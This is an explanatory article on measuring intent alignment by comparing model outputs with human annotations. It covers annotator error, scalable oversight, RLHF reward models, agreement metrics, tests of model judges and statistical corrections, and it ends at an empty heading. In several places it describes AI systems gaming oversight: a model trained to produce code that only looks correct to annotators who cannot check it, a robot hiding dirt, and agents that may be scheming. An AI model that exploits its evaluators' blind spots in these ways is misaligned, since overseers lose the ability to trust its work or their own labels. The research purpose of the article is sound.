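# Comparing language model outputs with human annotations to measure intent alignment

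## What is compared, and why the annotators can be wrong

Researchers usually test whether a language model does what people intend by comparing its outputs with human annotations. They ask people, called annotators, to label, rate or compare the outputs, and treat the results as evidence of how well the outputs serve whoever made the request. Annotators make mistakes, and they tend to make more as models take on work that the annotators could not do themselves.

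Suppose a shop owner asks a model for a script to remove duplicate entries from a customer list. The model returns forty lines of tidy code with a comment above each step. An annotator who cannot run the code reads it, sees nothing wrong and approves it. The script crashes on the shop's real list at the first customer with no date.

The owner wanted one entry per customer, with the newest address kept, but wrote only a request to remove duplicates, without saying which copy to keep. The annotator marked the answer as good. An expert who knew what the owner wanted and ran the script on the real list would have marked it as a failure.

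Researchers can directly observe the written request and the annotator's mark. They replace the fully informed expert with a reference label (also called a gold label), which the experiment treats as correct. This label usually comes from specialists or from an answer already known. Nobody has a record of what the owner wanted, so someone must guess it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to infer the intent of the person who wrote each prompt and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. They conceded that the guess could differ from what the user meant, since the annotators were not the users. In *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue that people often turn to an assistant while their goals are still abstract,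 and that an assistant that jumps to a finished product cuts short the thinking that would have refined those goals. If so, the user sometimes has no settled intent for an annotator to infer.

### Intent alignment and competence

The comparison is meant to measure intent alignment. The definition comes from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano called this "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

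The definition covers motive but not knowledge or ability. In Christiano's example, an assistant goes to buy apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned despite its mistake, and knowing H better would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. An aligned assistant would also consider whether to ask first, given how much the choice matters to H, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. In the shop's case, it might ask which address to keep.

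This makes intent alignment hard to judge from a label. The broken script could have come from a model that was trying to write working code but failed to allow for a missing date, or from one that training had pushed towards code that looks right to a reader who cannot run it. The output would be the same in both cases, and annotators and experts would mark it the same way. Christiano admits that the definition is imprecise, and that it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system. He also thinks it is a mistake to equate a system's motive with its training objective, because evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, and it does not follow that humans have an incentive to maximise it.

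Ouyang and colleagues wanted to measure honesty, which would mean comparing what a model states with what it believes. They couldn't inspect the model's beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true. Studies that compare outputs with annotations make a similar substitution when they score what the model did, and readers must still infer what it was trying to do. A pattern of errors supports that inference better than a single label can. If a model's mistakes are concentrated where annotators fail to check, that at least suggests it was trained to produce outputs that look right, whether or not they are.

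### Scalable oversight

The term "scalable oversight" dates from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which lists it among five practical research problems. Its running example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot's reward in training would depend on how happy the user would be after inspecting the result closely for a few hours. Nobody has hours to spend on every training example, so the trainers rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. A robot that sweeps the mess under the rug does well on these signals, even though a close inspection would leave the user unhappy. The remedy the paper discusses most is to give the system its true reward on a small fraction of occasions and have it learn which of the quicker signals predict that reward, and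 when.

In this version, the problem is that careful inspection is expensive, though it is assumed to give the right answer. Later definitions drop that assumption. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) cites both the expense of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of outputs such as book summaries or long programs. Scalable oversight now means methods for supervising models on tasks that people cannot easily check without help.

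This shift matters for experiments because more hours in the office would improve the inspector's verdict, but more hours with the script may not help an annotator who cannot program and has no way to run it. That annotator needs help or must be replaced. When Bowman and colleagues wrote, no system broadly exceeded human abilities, so they proposed using tasks on which specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and the model both fail, a design known as sandwiching. In 2026, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues described AI systems in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* as increasingly exceeding human performance in competition mathematics and coding. In such fields, fewer and fewer people can supply a reference label by inspection, so researchers depend more on known answers and on tests that execute the code.

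### What annotators supply, and what training makes of it

Annotations take four main forms.

| Form | What the annotator supplies | The shop's script |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Which of two outputs is better | Prefers it to a terse script that works |
| Rating | A score on a fixed scale | 6 out of 7 for overall quality |
| Rubric item | An answer to a set question, often yes or no | "Follows the instruction": yes |
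| Marked error | The place where the output goes wrong, and how | Marks nothing; passes over the faulty line |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used pairwise choice to train simulated robots and players of Atari video games. Contractors watched two clips lasting a second or two and chose the better one, called a tie or declared the clips incomparable. In some domains people found this easier than giving an absolute score, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning what they preferred. Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons faster by asking annotators to rank between four and nine outputs at once, since a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. They also gathered ratings from 1 to 7 and yes-or-no answers on points such as whether an output made up facts or kept to a constraint in the instruction. The more specific forms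 are more useful for studying annotator error, because a faulty line left unmarked shows exactly what the annotator missed, while a choice in favour of the broken script doesn't record the reason for it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these labels into a training signal. Ouyang and colleagues first trained a language model to imitate answers written by annotators. They then collected comparisons and trained a second model, the reward model, to give each output a score, r, that predicts which outputs annotators would prefer for a given prompt. In this step, developers assume that an annotator prefers output A to output B with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), and they adjust the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of one point gives about 73%, and a gap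 of three gives about 95%. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model trained by imitation. About 40 contractors supplied the labels for InstructGPT. The reward model was trained on rankings for 33,000 prompts, and the last stage used another 31,000 prompts with only the reward model's scores and no human labels.

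The method worked very well by the annotators' measure. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3, the model it was built from, 85% of the time. They even preferred the outputs of a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. But the reward model learns the annotators' mistakes along with their good judgement. Christiano and colleagues partly allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however obvious the difference between two clips. Collecting more labels tends to average out random errors like these, but not systematic errors, which annotators tend to share.

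InstructGPT is a probable example. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues thought the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspected that the model hedged because their instructions told annotators to reward epistemic humility. The annotators may have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to favour them too. Ouyang and colleagues did not test this explanation. They did have the models rated by a second group of annotators, who had produced none of the training data, and this group liked InstructGPT about as much as the first group had. That is good evidence that the preference was not peculiar to the first group, but the comparison could not reveal a mistake that both groups make.

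### Questions of fact and questions of preference

Whether the script runs is a question of fact, so the annotator who approved it was wrong, and agreement from ten colleagues would not have changed that. But the annotator is partly the authority on whether a comment above every step is helpful, because that depends on preference.

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda of UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute), limits its problem of systematic human error to questions of fact. It assumes that the quality of an output is knowable in theory, even if nobody can discern it immediately. On questions of value, *Human-AI Complementarity*, an essay on oversight, makes the case for the annotator's authority. It argues that something is a human value only if humans hold it, so an action that no human would endorse, even under the best conditions for judging, is by definition not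 aligned with human values. The essay also grants that people can be wrong about their own values and about what those values imply for a real decision.

Annotators' preferences can also differ from users', as when a contractor and a shop owner have different tastes in code comments. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned their models to a particular set of people: annotators who mostly spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, the researchers who wrote the annotators' instructions, and the customers whose prompts they used. Preferences can also change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form some of their preferences while interacting with the system, so the system helps produce its own training signal. Testing whether preferences are satisfied then can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that has shaped what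 they want.

If two annotators disagree about whether the script runs, at least one of them is mistaken, and a sound reference label shows which. Both may be right when they disagree about the comments, so a reference label settled by majority vote records only which view was more common. A single rating for "overall quality" mixes the two kinds of question, so a mismatch with the reference label could come from a mistake or a difference of opinion. Experiments on annotator error rely on tasks with known answers to avoid this problem, but those tasks are less like ordinary use. In Ouyang and colleagues' data, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, against about 18% for classification and question answering.

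### Five bottlenecks in human supervision

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal et al., 2026) notes that alignment training uses human judgement at every stage, from curating data and learning preferences to auditing finished systems and overseeing them in use. It names five bottlenecks in this supervision, and work by other researchers provides examples of most of them.

One reason annotators can be wrong is that human judgement is biased and sensitive to context. An irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer, and an arbitrary number can skew their estimates. People also stop searching once they find something good enough, so an annotator might stop checking a forty-line script after ten lines without errors. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* argues that these distortions contaminate the feedback behind commercial AI systems, but adds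 that researchers have rarely applied the psychology of bias to judgements of open-ended text. The size of the effect on such judgements is therefore uncertain.

Annotators can also hold conflicting views of good behaviour. The model then learns an aggregate of those views, whether or not anyone chose the rule for combining them, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of text that disproportionately affects a minority group, whose preferences one might want to weight more heavily than the average. Their own data would have made this difficult. Their annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and to save money the researchers had only one person label most comparisons, which hides the disagreement.

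Limited time restricts how carefully annotators can check outputs and how many they can check. The contractors who compared pairs of robot clips for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per pair on average. That may be enough time to judge a two-second clip, but it is far too little for forty lines of code. High volume also makes it hard to stay alert for rare failures when nearly everything is fine, a problem UK AISI raises for people who audit AI systems' actions.

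Annotators' limited counterfactual reasoning matters because the worth of an output often depends on what would happen if someone acted on it. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked annotators whether an output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class. Annotators could answer these from the output alone, but their answers measured something other than harm.

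The shop's script mainly illustrates the remaining bottleneck, expertise-limited verification. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a much harder case, in which someone has to decide how far an experiment on one AI model, built to display a particular flaw, bears on whether a different AI agent is scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own). Many oversight protocols, fixed procedures that a weaker judge uses to evaluate a stronger model, break a large question into smaller ones and assume that a person can judge each one correctly. Experts are likely to disagree on smaller questions like this one. Splitting the question still helps if every piece is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that holds in alignment research. Running the shop's script would have exposed the annotator's mistake within seconds. No such test exists for the relevance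 of an experiment, and a reference label from one expert would include that expert's errors.

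## The metrics, and what annotator error does to them

Comparing a model with human annotators starts with two sets of labels for the same outputs, and a metric summarizes how the two sets relate in one number. In some studies, the labels grade the answers of the model being tested. In others, the model acts as a judge, grading outputs in place of an annotator, and researchers compare its grades with people's. Both kinds of study use the same metrics.

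| Metric | Formula | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | matching labels / all labels | Quick comparison of two raters |
| Cohen's kappa | (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) | Agreement of two raters beyond chance |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ | The same for larger panels, with gaps or ordered scales |
| Rank correlation (Kendall's tau) | (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs | Scores and rankings |
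| Win rate | comparisons won / all comparisons | Pairwise choices between two models |
| False positive rate | good outputs flagged / all good outputs | Searches for faults |
| Brier score | mean of (p − y)² | Calibration of stated confidence |
| Gap recovered | (method − weak) / (expert − weak) | Tests of oversight methods |

In the formula for kappa, pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each of the two raters kept their own share of yes and no labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when the two sets of labels are identical, 0 when agreement is at chance level and negative when it is below chance. Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead. Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if everyone's labels were pooled and reassigned at random. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) uses alpha because it can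 handle several annotators, missing labels and ordered categories.

Kendall's tau compares how two rankings order each pair of outputs. If a judge and an annotator rank five outputs identically except that two neighbours are swapped, nine of the ten pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Spearman's coefficient, the other common rank correlation, uses the differences in rank and gives 0.9 for the same swap.

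For the Brier score, p is the probability that a judge gives to "yes", and y is 1 if the label is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". Lower scores are better. A judge that always answers 50% scores 0.25, and one that is always certain and always right scores 0.

Gap recovered appears mostly in tests of scalable oversight. "Weak" is the accuracy with weak supervision, such as from an unaided non-expert, and "expert" is the accuracy with expert supervision. If these are 60% and 90%, a new method that reaches 75% has recovered half the gap, for a score of 0.5. A negative score means the method did worse than weak supervision. The score is unstable when the gap is small. If expert supervision reached only 65%, a one-point change in the method's accuracy would change the score by 0.2, and on a test of 200 questions each accuracy figure has a standard error of about three points.

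### Raw agreement when faults are rare

Suppose a model and an annotator each check 100 outputs for faults. Each flags five, but they have only one flagged output in common.

| | Annotator flags | Annotator passes |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags | 1 | 4 |
| Model passes | 4 | 91 |

If two raters each flag 5 of 100 outputs and agree on 92 of the 100, much of that agreement could be chance. Two raters who flag 5% of outputs at random would both flag an output 0.25% of the time and both pass it 90.25% of the time, so they would agree on 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, and alpha rounds to the same value. A model that never flagged anything would agree with either rater on 95% of outputs, but its kappa would be 0.

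If the annotator's labels are correct, the model flags 4 of the 95 good outputs, a false positive rate of about 4%, but catches only one of the five faults. Youden's J is the share of faults caught minus the false positive rate, and here it is also about 0.16. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for J as the measure for choosing among model judges. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that J is attractive because it does not depend on how common the faults are.

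Kappa depends on how often each rater flags outputs, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) stresses. If the annotator flags five of 100 outputs and a more cautious model flags twenty, including all five of the annotator's, agreement is 85% and kappa is about 0.35. No model that flags twenty could score higher against this annotator. A low kappa can therefore come from a different threshold for flagging, and readers need the underlying counts to tell whether it does. The same figures for pairs of people also help. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.71 between its judge and its annotators and 0.76 between the annotators themselves.

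### When the annotator is wrong

Kappa discounts lucky matches, but it has no term for the annotator's mistakes. To see what those do, take yes-or-no labels and suppose that the annotator is right with probability h and the model with probability m. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that the model is no more likely to slip on the outputs that trip the annotator than on any others. With only two possible labels, the two match when both are right, which happens with probability hm, and when both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − h)(1 − m). So

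agreement = hm + (1 − h)(1 − m).

This gives the first two rows below for an annotator who is right 80% of the time. The last row does not assume independence.

| Model | True accuracy | Agreement with the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Usually right | 95% | 77% |
| Perfect | 100% | 80% |
| Copies the annotator, mistakes included | 80% | 100% |

The least accurate model of the three gets the highest score. The perfect model can't score above 80%, because it disagrees with the annotator on every output the annotator gets wrong. Differences between good models also shrink. Each point of true accuracy adds only 2h − 1 points of agreement, or 0.6 here, so the five-point gap in accuracy between the first two models becomes a three-point gap in agreement.

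The perfect model still scores below 1 when measured with kappa. If half of the outputs are faulty, its kappa against this annotator is 0.6. If only 5% are faulty and the annotator still mislabels a fifth of both the good and the faulty outputs, the annotator flags 23% of the outputs, most of them wrongly, and the model's kappa falls to about 0.22.

If researchers know h, they can run the formula backwards:

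m = (agreement + h − 1) / (2h − 1).

An agreement of 77% then gives (0.77 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.95, which is the model's true accuracy. But dividing by 2h − 1 magnifies any error in the agreement figure. With 400 labelled outputs, the 95% margin of error is about four points on the agreement and about seven on the recovered accuracy. If the annotator is right only 60% of the time, the error grows fivefold, and at 50% the labels carry no information about the model. A wrong guess about h also distorts the estimate. Researchers who believed that the annotator was right 85% of the time would put the model's accuracy at 89% instead of 95%.

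Real annotators seldom err equally in both directions. Someone who can't run code will miss many faults but may raise few false alarms. Write f for the true share of faulty outputs, s for the share of faults that the annotator catches and a for the false positive rate. The annotator then flags a share fs + (1 − f)a of the outputs, and solving for f gives

f = (share flagged − a) / (s − a).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. If 5% of outputs are faulty, and the annotator catches 60% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, the annotator flags 7.75% of all outputs, and about six in ten of those flags are false. Given those two rates, the formula recovers the true 5% from the 7.75%.

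The correction divides by Youden's J, and Fiedler studied what happens when J is small or differs between models. The usual shortcut is to measure a model judge's error rates once, on one model's answers, and reuse them for other models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the judge Mistral Large had a J of about 0.09 when grading Gemma 3 12B and about 0.38 when grading Qwen 2.5 7B. Reusing error rates under such conditions can make the better model appear worse, with a confidence interval that excludes the true value. In simulations with large differences in J, the reused correction did worse than the raw scores.

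### Shared errors

All of this arithmetic assumes that the annotator's errors and the model's are independent. The earlier annotator was right on 80 outputs in 100. If a model is right on 85 and its errors are independent of the annotator's, both will be wrong on about three outputs. If both are instead wrong on six, then both are right on 71, and they agree on 77 in total. The 95% model with independent errors had the same agreement score, so the inverted formula again returns 95%. Three extra shared errors per hundred outputs therefore make the model's error rate appear to be 5% when it is 15%.

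In general, shared errors add twice the covariance between the two raters' correctness to the agreement. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that a version of kappa isolates this term. This version uses labels of "right" and "wrong" instead of the raters' answers, and calculates chance agreement with the formula above for independent errors. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced the measure, called error consistency, to compare image classifiers with people. Error consistency is 0 for the 95% model and about 0.21 for the 85% model, so it distinguishes two cases that raw agreement does not. If two raters are equally accurate, and one copies the other on some share of the items and answers independently on the rest, error consistency equals that share. However, researchers can compute it only if they know which answers are right.

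Corrections in current use often assume that human and machine errors are unrelated. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes this assumption when it adjusts accuracy scores for disagreement between human and machine labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) analyzes the case in which fallible people supply the labels for measuring a judge's error rates. Treating their labels as the truth measures the judge's agreement with those people, which can differ a good deal from its accuracy. A correction exists, but it requires known human error rates and independent errors. Later sections describe evidence that models share errors with one another, which makes independence doubtful when one model grades another. For instance, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves because of these shared errors.

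More annotators do not solve it either. With repeated labels, researchers can estimate accuracy without any known answers, using a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) traces later work on noisy labels back to this method. For example, suppose three annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently. The agreement formula implies that any two of them agree on 68% of outputs. Researchers can work back from 68% to 80% because 80% is the only accuracy above one half that would produce this figure for all three pairs. Now suppose that ten outputs in every hundred fool all three annotators, and that each makes another ten mistakes independently. They are still right 80% of the time, but each pair now agrees on about 82%, and the same calculation puts their accuracy at 90% because it counts the shared mistakes as correct answers.

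Summaries provide a real example of such a mistake. By the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if its source supports every sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found evidence that annotators often approve a summary when most of its sentences are supported. An equally lenient judge then agrees with the labels better than a judge that applies the definition.

### Win rates, correlations, confidence and recovered gaps

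Win rates follow the same formula as agreement. If model A's output is better in 70% of comparisons and annotators pick the better output 80% of the time, A wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62%. Independent errors pull a win rate towards 50% without changing which model is ahead, but systematic errors can reverse the order. This can happen when annotators who cannot run code choose between scripts by their comments.

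Random annotator error limits how highly a judge's scores can correlate with a panel's. The reliability of a panel's average score, R, is roughly the correlation to expect between that average and the average of another panel of the same kind and size. Even a perfect judge can expect a correlation of no more than the square root of R, so a reliability of 0.79 caps it at 0.89. Dividing the observed correlation by this ceiling corrects for random error, but it does not show whether the panel measured the right thing. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026), one judge's scores correlated 0.55 on average with an expert panel and 0.04 with a panel of crowdworkers, although both panels were reliable. Correlation also falls when the human scores vary little. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), judges scored whether two records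 describe the same thing, and annotators gave high scores to every true match. Such a narrow spread lowers a rank correlation regardless of the judge's quality.

Annotator error distorts the Brier score less obviously, by rewarding a judge for being less confident than it should be. A judge that is always certain and always right scores 0 against true labels, but 0.20 if a random 20% of the labels are wrong. If it reported 80% confidence in its correct answers, its score against those flawed labels would improve to 0.16. A developer who picked judges by this score would therefore choose one that predicts the annotator's labels over one that gives the true labels with certainty.

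Independent errors in the reference labels have little effect on gap recovered. Suppose the labels are right 90% of the time. True accuracies of 60%, 75% and 90% are then measured as 58%, 70% and 82%, and the method still recovers 12 points of 24, or 0.5. Every accuracy shrinks towards 50% in the same proportion, so the ratio doesn't change. The ratio does change if the experts whose accuracy sets the top of the scale also wrote the reference labels. Their measured accuracy is then 100%, because they are compared with themselves, so the gap appears to be 42 points and the same method seems to recover only 0.29 of it. Published values of gap recovered therefore depend on where the reference labels came from, and values based on known answers are the safest.

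### Replacing an annotator with a model: the alternative annotator test

Researchers have not agreed on a kappa value at which a model judge is good enough to replace human annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. It compares the judge with each annotator in turn, using the other annotators as the standard.

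1. At least three people label a random sample of outputs, usually 50 to 100, and the judge labels the same sample.
2. The researchers set one annotator aside; call her Carla. For each output, they work out what share of the other annotators chose the judge's label, and what share chose Carla's. For numerical ratings they use the typical distance between scores instead.
3. The judge earns a point on an output if it matches the others at least as well as Carla does. Carla earns a point if she matches them at least as well as the judge does, so both earn one for a tie. Dividing by the number of outputs gives each a success rate.
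4. A paired t-test checks whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than Carla's rate minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the cost of human labour. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
5. The researchers repeat this for every annotator and apply a standard correction for running several tests at once, which limits the expected share of false wins to 5%.
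6. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

The allowance can change the result. Suppose that on 100 outputs the judge matches the other annotators better on 12, Carla on 16, and the two tie on 72. Their success rates are 84% and 88%. With these counts, the judge fails to beat Carla if she is a crowdworker (p ≈ 0.13) but beats her if she is an expert (p ≈ 0.002). A judge that passes may therefore be slightly worse than the annotators but much cheaper. For comparing one judge with another, Calderon and colleagues recommend the judge's average success rate across annotators, which doesn't depend on ε.

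They tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt, but results could vary within a single task. On images of skin lesions, for example, every model tested passed on colour features, such as the number of colours, but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

The procedure requires the same people to label the whole sample, which is rare in crowdsourcing. Omar and colleagues, who include the three inventors of the original test, removed this requirement. Their version repeatedly draws three human labels for each output, swaps one at random for the judge's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The judge passes if the researchers can rule out at the 5% level that the swap raises disagreement by more than a tenth. In simulations with known answers, both versions accepted judges worse than the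 annotators at the same rate, but the new version accepted more of the better judges. With newer models, judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings of judge and dataset, or 95 when each used its best prompt. Judges that answered at random began to pass when alpha among the humans was below 0.1, so the researchers advise against using the method when it is below 0.2.

Both versions measure how well a judge could replace an annotator, but neither can establish that the judge is right. Calderon and colleagues prove that for categorical labels, a judge that always predicts the annotators' majority vote gets the highest possible success rate. Suppose three annotators all approve the shop's script from the previous section, which they cannot run. A judge that runs the script and rejects it matches none of them. Whichever annotator the researchers set aside matches the other two, and so beats the judge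 on that output. If such cases are common, the judge fails because it catches errors that the annotators miss.

That is the worst case, and the available evidence suggests that the test does track accuracy when annotators are mostly right. Omar and colleagues had reference labels for one set of images, on which an average annotator was 94% accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. They count bias shared by people and the judge as a limitation of every test that relies on human labels, though when they simulated such a bias, the test still accepted fewer than 5% of the worse judges. People are good at sorting small photographs by what they show, so the result gives little evidence about tasks that are beyond the annotators' ability.

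### Correcting many model labels with a few human ones

Researchers can also keep some human labels and use them to measure the judge's bias. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for the sciences generally, does this with a guarantee about the result. To estimate an average, such as the share of a model's outputs that people would approve, it takes the judge's average on a large unlabelled set and subtracts the judge's average error on a small set that people have labelled:

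estimate = (judge's average on N outputs) − (average of judge's label − human label on n outputs).

Suppose a judge approves 82% of 10,000 outputs. Annotators label a separate random sample of 200 and approve 148, or 74%. The judge approves 166 of the same 200, or 83%. That is nine percentage points higher than the annotators' rate, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 outputs is 82% − 9%, or 73%.

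The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of σ²(judge − human)/n + σ²(judge)/N, where σ² is variance. When N is large, the second term is close to zero, and the width depends mainly on the number of human labels, n, and how much the judge's errors vary from output to output. If the judge wrongly approves 24 of the 200 human-labeled outputs and wrongly rejects 6, the margin is 5.3 points, compared with 6.1 from the human labels alone. Even unlimited judge labels would reduce the margin only to 5.2 points, because the uncertainty about the judge's bias would remain.

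The method makes no assumption about how the judge works or how accurate it is. Its basic form does assume that the labelled and unlabelled outputs are random samples from the same population, and that nobody used the human labels in the sample to build the judge. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023), a separate study, confirmed that the method's intervals contain the true value as often as they should, and found that an earlier method's intervals do so only under very strong assumptions.

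With a poor judge, the original formula can give a wider interval than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge's labels a weight between 0 and 1, chosen to make the interval as narrow as possible. In the example, the best weight is about two thirds, and the margin falls to 5.0 points, about what 300 human labels would give without a judge.

Prediction-powered inference treats the human labels as the truth, so it does not correct annotator error. If a tenth of the outputs are scripts that crash but look fine to the annotators, the true share of good outputs might be 63%. The corrected estimate is still 73%, because it estimates the share the annotators would approve. The true value lies well outside the interval, and more labels from the same annotators would narrow the interval around the wrong number. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the small labelled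 set, so it makes sense to spend the budget on a few labels from experts, or from running the code, rather than on many from people who cannot check the work.

### How many human labels a judge can save

In the example, the judge made 200 human labels worth about 300, a multiplier of about 1.5. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that this multiplier has a low limit when the model under test is better than its judge. They call it the sample efficiency factor and show that it is at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. They also show that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge's rate of agreement with the true scores is at least 50% but no higher than the share of outputs that the model gets right. The factor is then at most 2, however many labels the judge supplies.

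For example, suppose a new model is wrong on only 5 outputs in 100, and the judge also makes 5 mistakes per 100. The most useful such judge catches all five faults and raises five false alarms. Half of its flags are wrong, so people still have to sort out which, and the factor is 1.9. A judge that passes every output also has 95% agreement, but it saves no human labels.

The proof holds under particular conditions:

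- Scores are yes or no, for the model and for the judge. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that report probabilities, but there they prove it only for prediction-powered inference.
- The method of correction gives the right answer on average, whatever the judge's bias.
- The researchers choose at random which outputs people label, and the correction makes no use of what the prompts contain.
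- The judge is no better at grading than the model is at the task. If the judge makes only a fraction ε of the model's mistakes, the ceiling rises to 2/ε, so a judge with half as many errors could multiply the labels by up to four.

The last condition leaves the most room for large savings. Grading can be much easier than doing the task, as when a judge can run the shop's script, and the theorem then doesn't rule out large savings. Yet in tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers, the factor for yes-or-no judges stayed below 2, often far below, except when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one. A sampling method that splits the outputs into groups and corrects each separately rarely beat the limit for the strongest models either.

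Without correction, a judge that usually agrees with the true scores can still rank models wrongly. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Its raw scores can then guarantee the order of two models only if they differ by more than 30 points, and leading models usually differ by a few. They also describe a case in which the ranking reverses. Suppose each model correctly answers every yes-or-no question that the judge does, plus some that the judge gets wrong. If the judge's answers are used as the key, those extra correct answers count as mistakes, so the best model comes last.

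Dorner and colleagues note that these results apply equally to machine judges and to crowdworkers whose labels stand in for those of experts. If the crowdworkers' majority vote is less accurate than the model they are grading, then under the same conditions even an unlimited number of their votes helps no more than doubling the number of expert labels.

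## What theory says can be learned from mistaken feedback

Developers who train a reward model on annotators' choices already assume that some of those choices are wrong. The formula they use, given earlier for InstructGPT, is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The model assumes that each output has a true value to the annotator, r, and that annotators judge this value with random error. They often pick the worse of two outputs when the difference in r is small, but rarely when it is large.

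On that assumption, annotators' mistakes show how much more they value one script than another. If they never made mistakes, their choices would show only which script they valued more. If they pick script A 88% of the time, its score is two points higher than script B's. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a proof that a complete set of such percentages determines every score, apart from a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect which output is best.

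### Random and systematic errors

If five annotators judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. If the wrong answer is polished, like the shop's script with its comment above every step, each annotator might be right only 40% of the time, and the majority would then be right only 32% of the time. With 101 annotators, the majority would be right on almost every ordinary question but on only about 2% of those with a polished wrong answer.

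The annotators vote independently in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether they are right more or less than half the time. A reward model has the same weakness. If annotators pick the right answer 40% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model scores the polished wrong answer about 0.4 points higher, and more comparisons make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

Voting can raise average accuracy while making results worse on the questions where annotators most need help. For example, if a fifth of the questions have polished wrong answers, single annotators are right 64% of the time overall and majorities of five are right 73% of the time, but the majorities do worse than single annotators on that fifth.

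Feedback alone can't show whether annotators pick the better output more or less than half the time. Many versions of the model multiply the gap in scores by a number, β, that represents how reliably annotators pick the better output. Reversing the sign of both β and every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The same data therefore fit both annotators who want working scripts and usually pick them and annotators who want broken scripts and usually fail to pick them. Developers rule out the absurd second explanation by assumption, not from the data. Lang and colleagues cite a more general result by Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) that, without further assumptions, nobody can learn both what people want and how they err from their choices. Any correction for systematic error therefore needs information from outside the feedback.

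### When annotators see only part of the work

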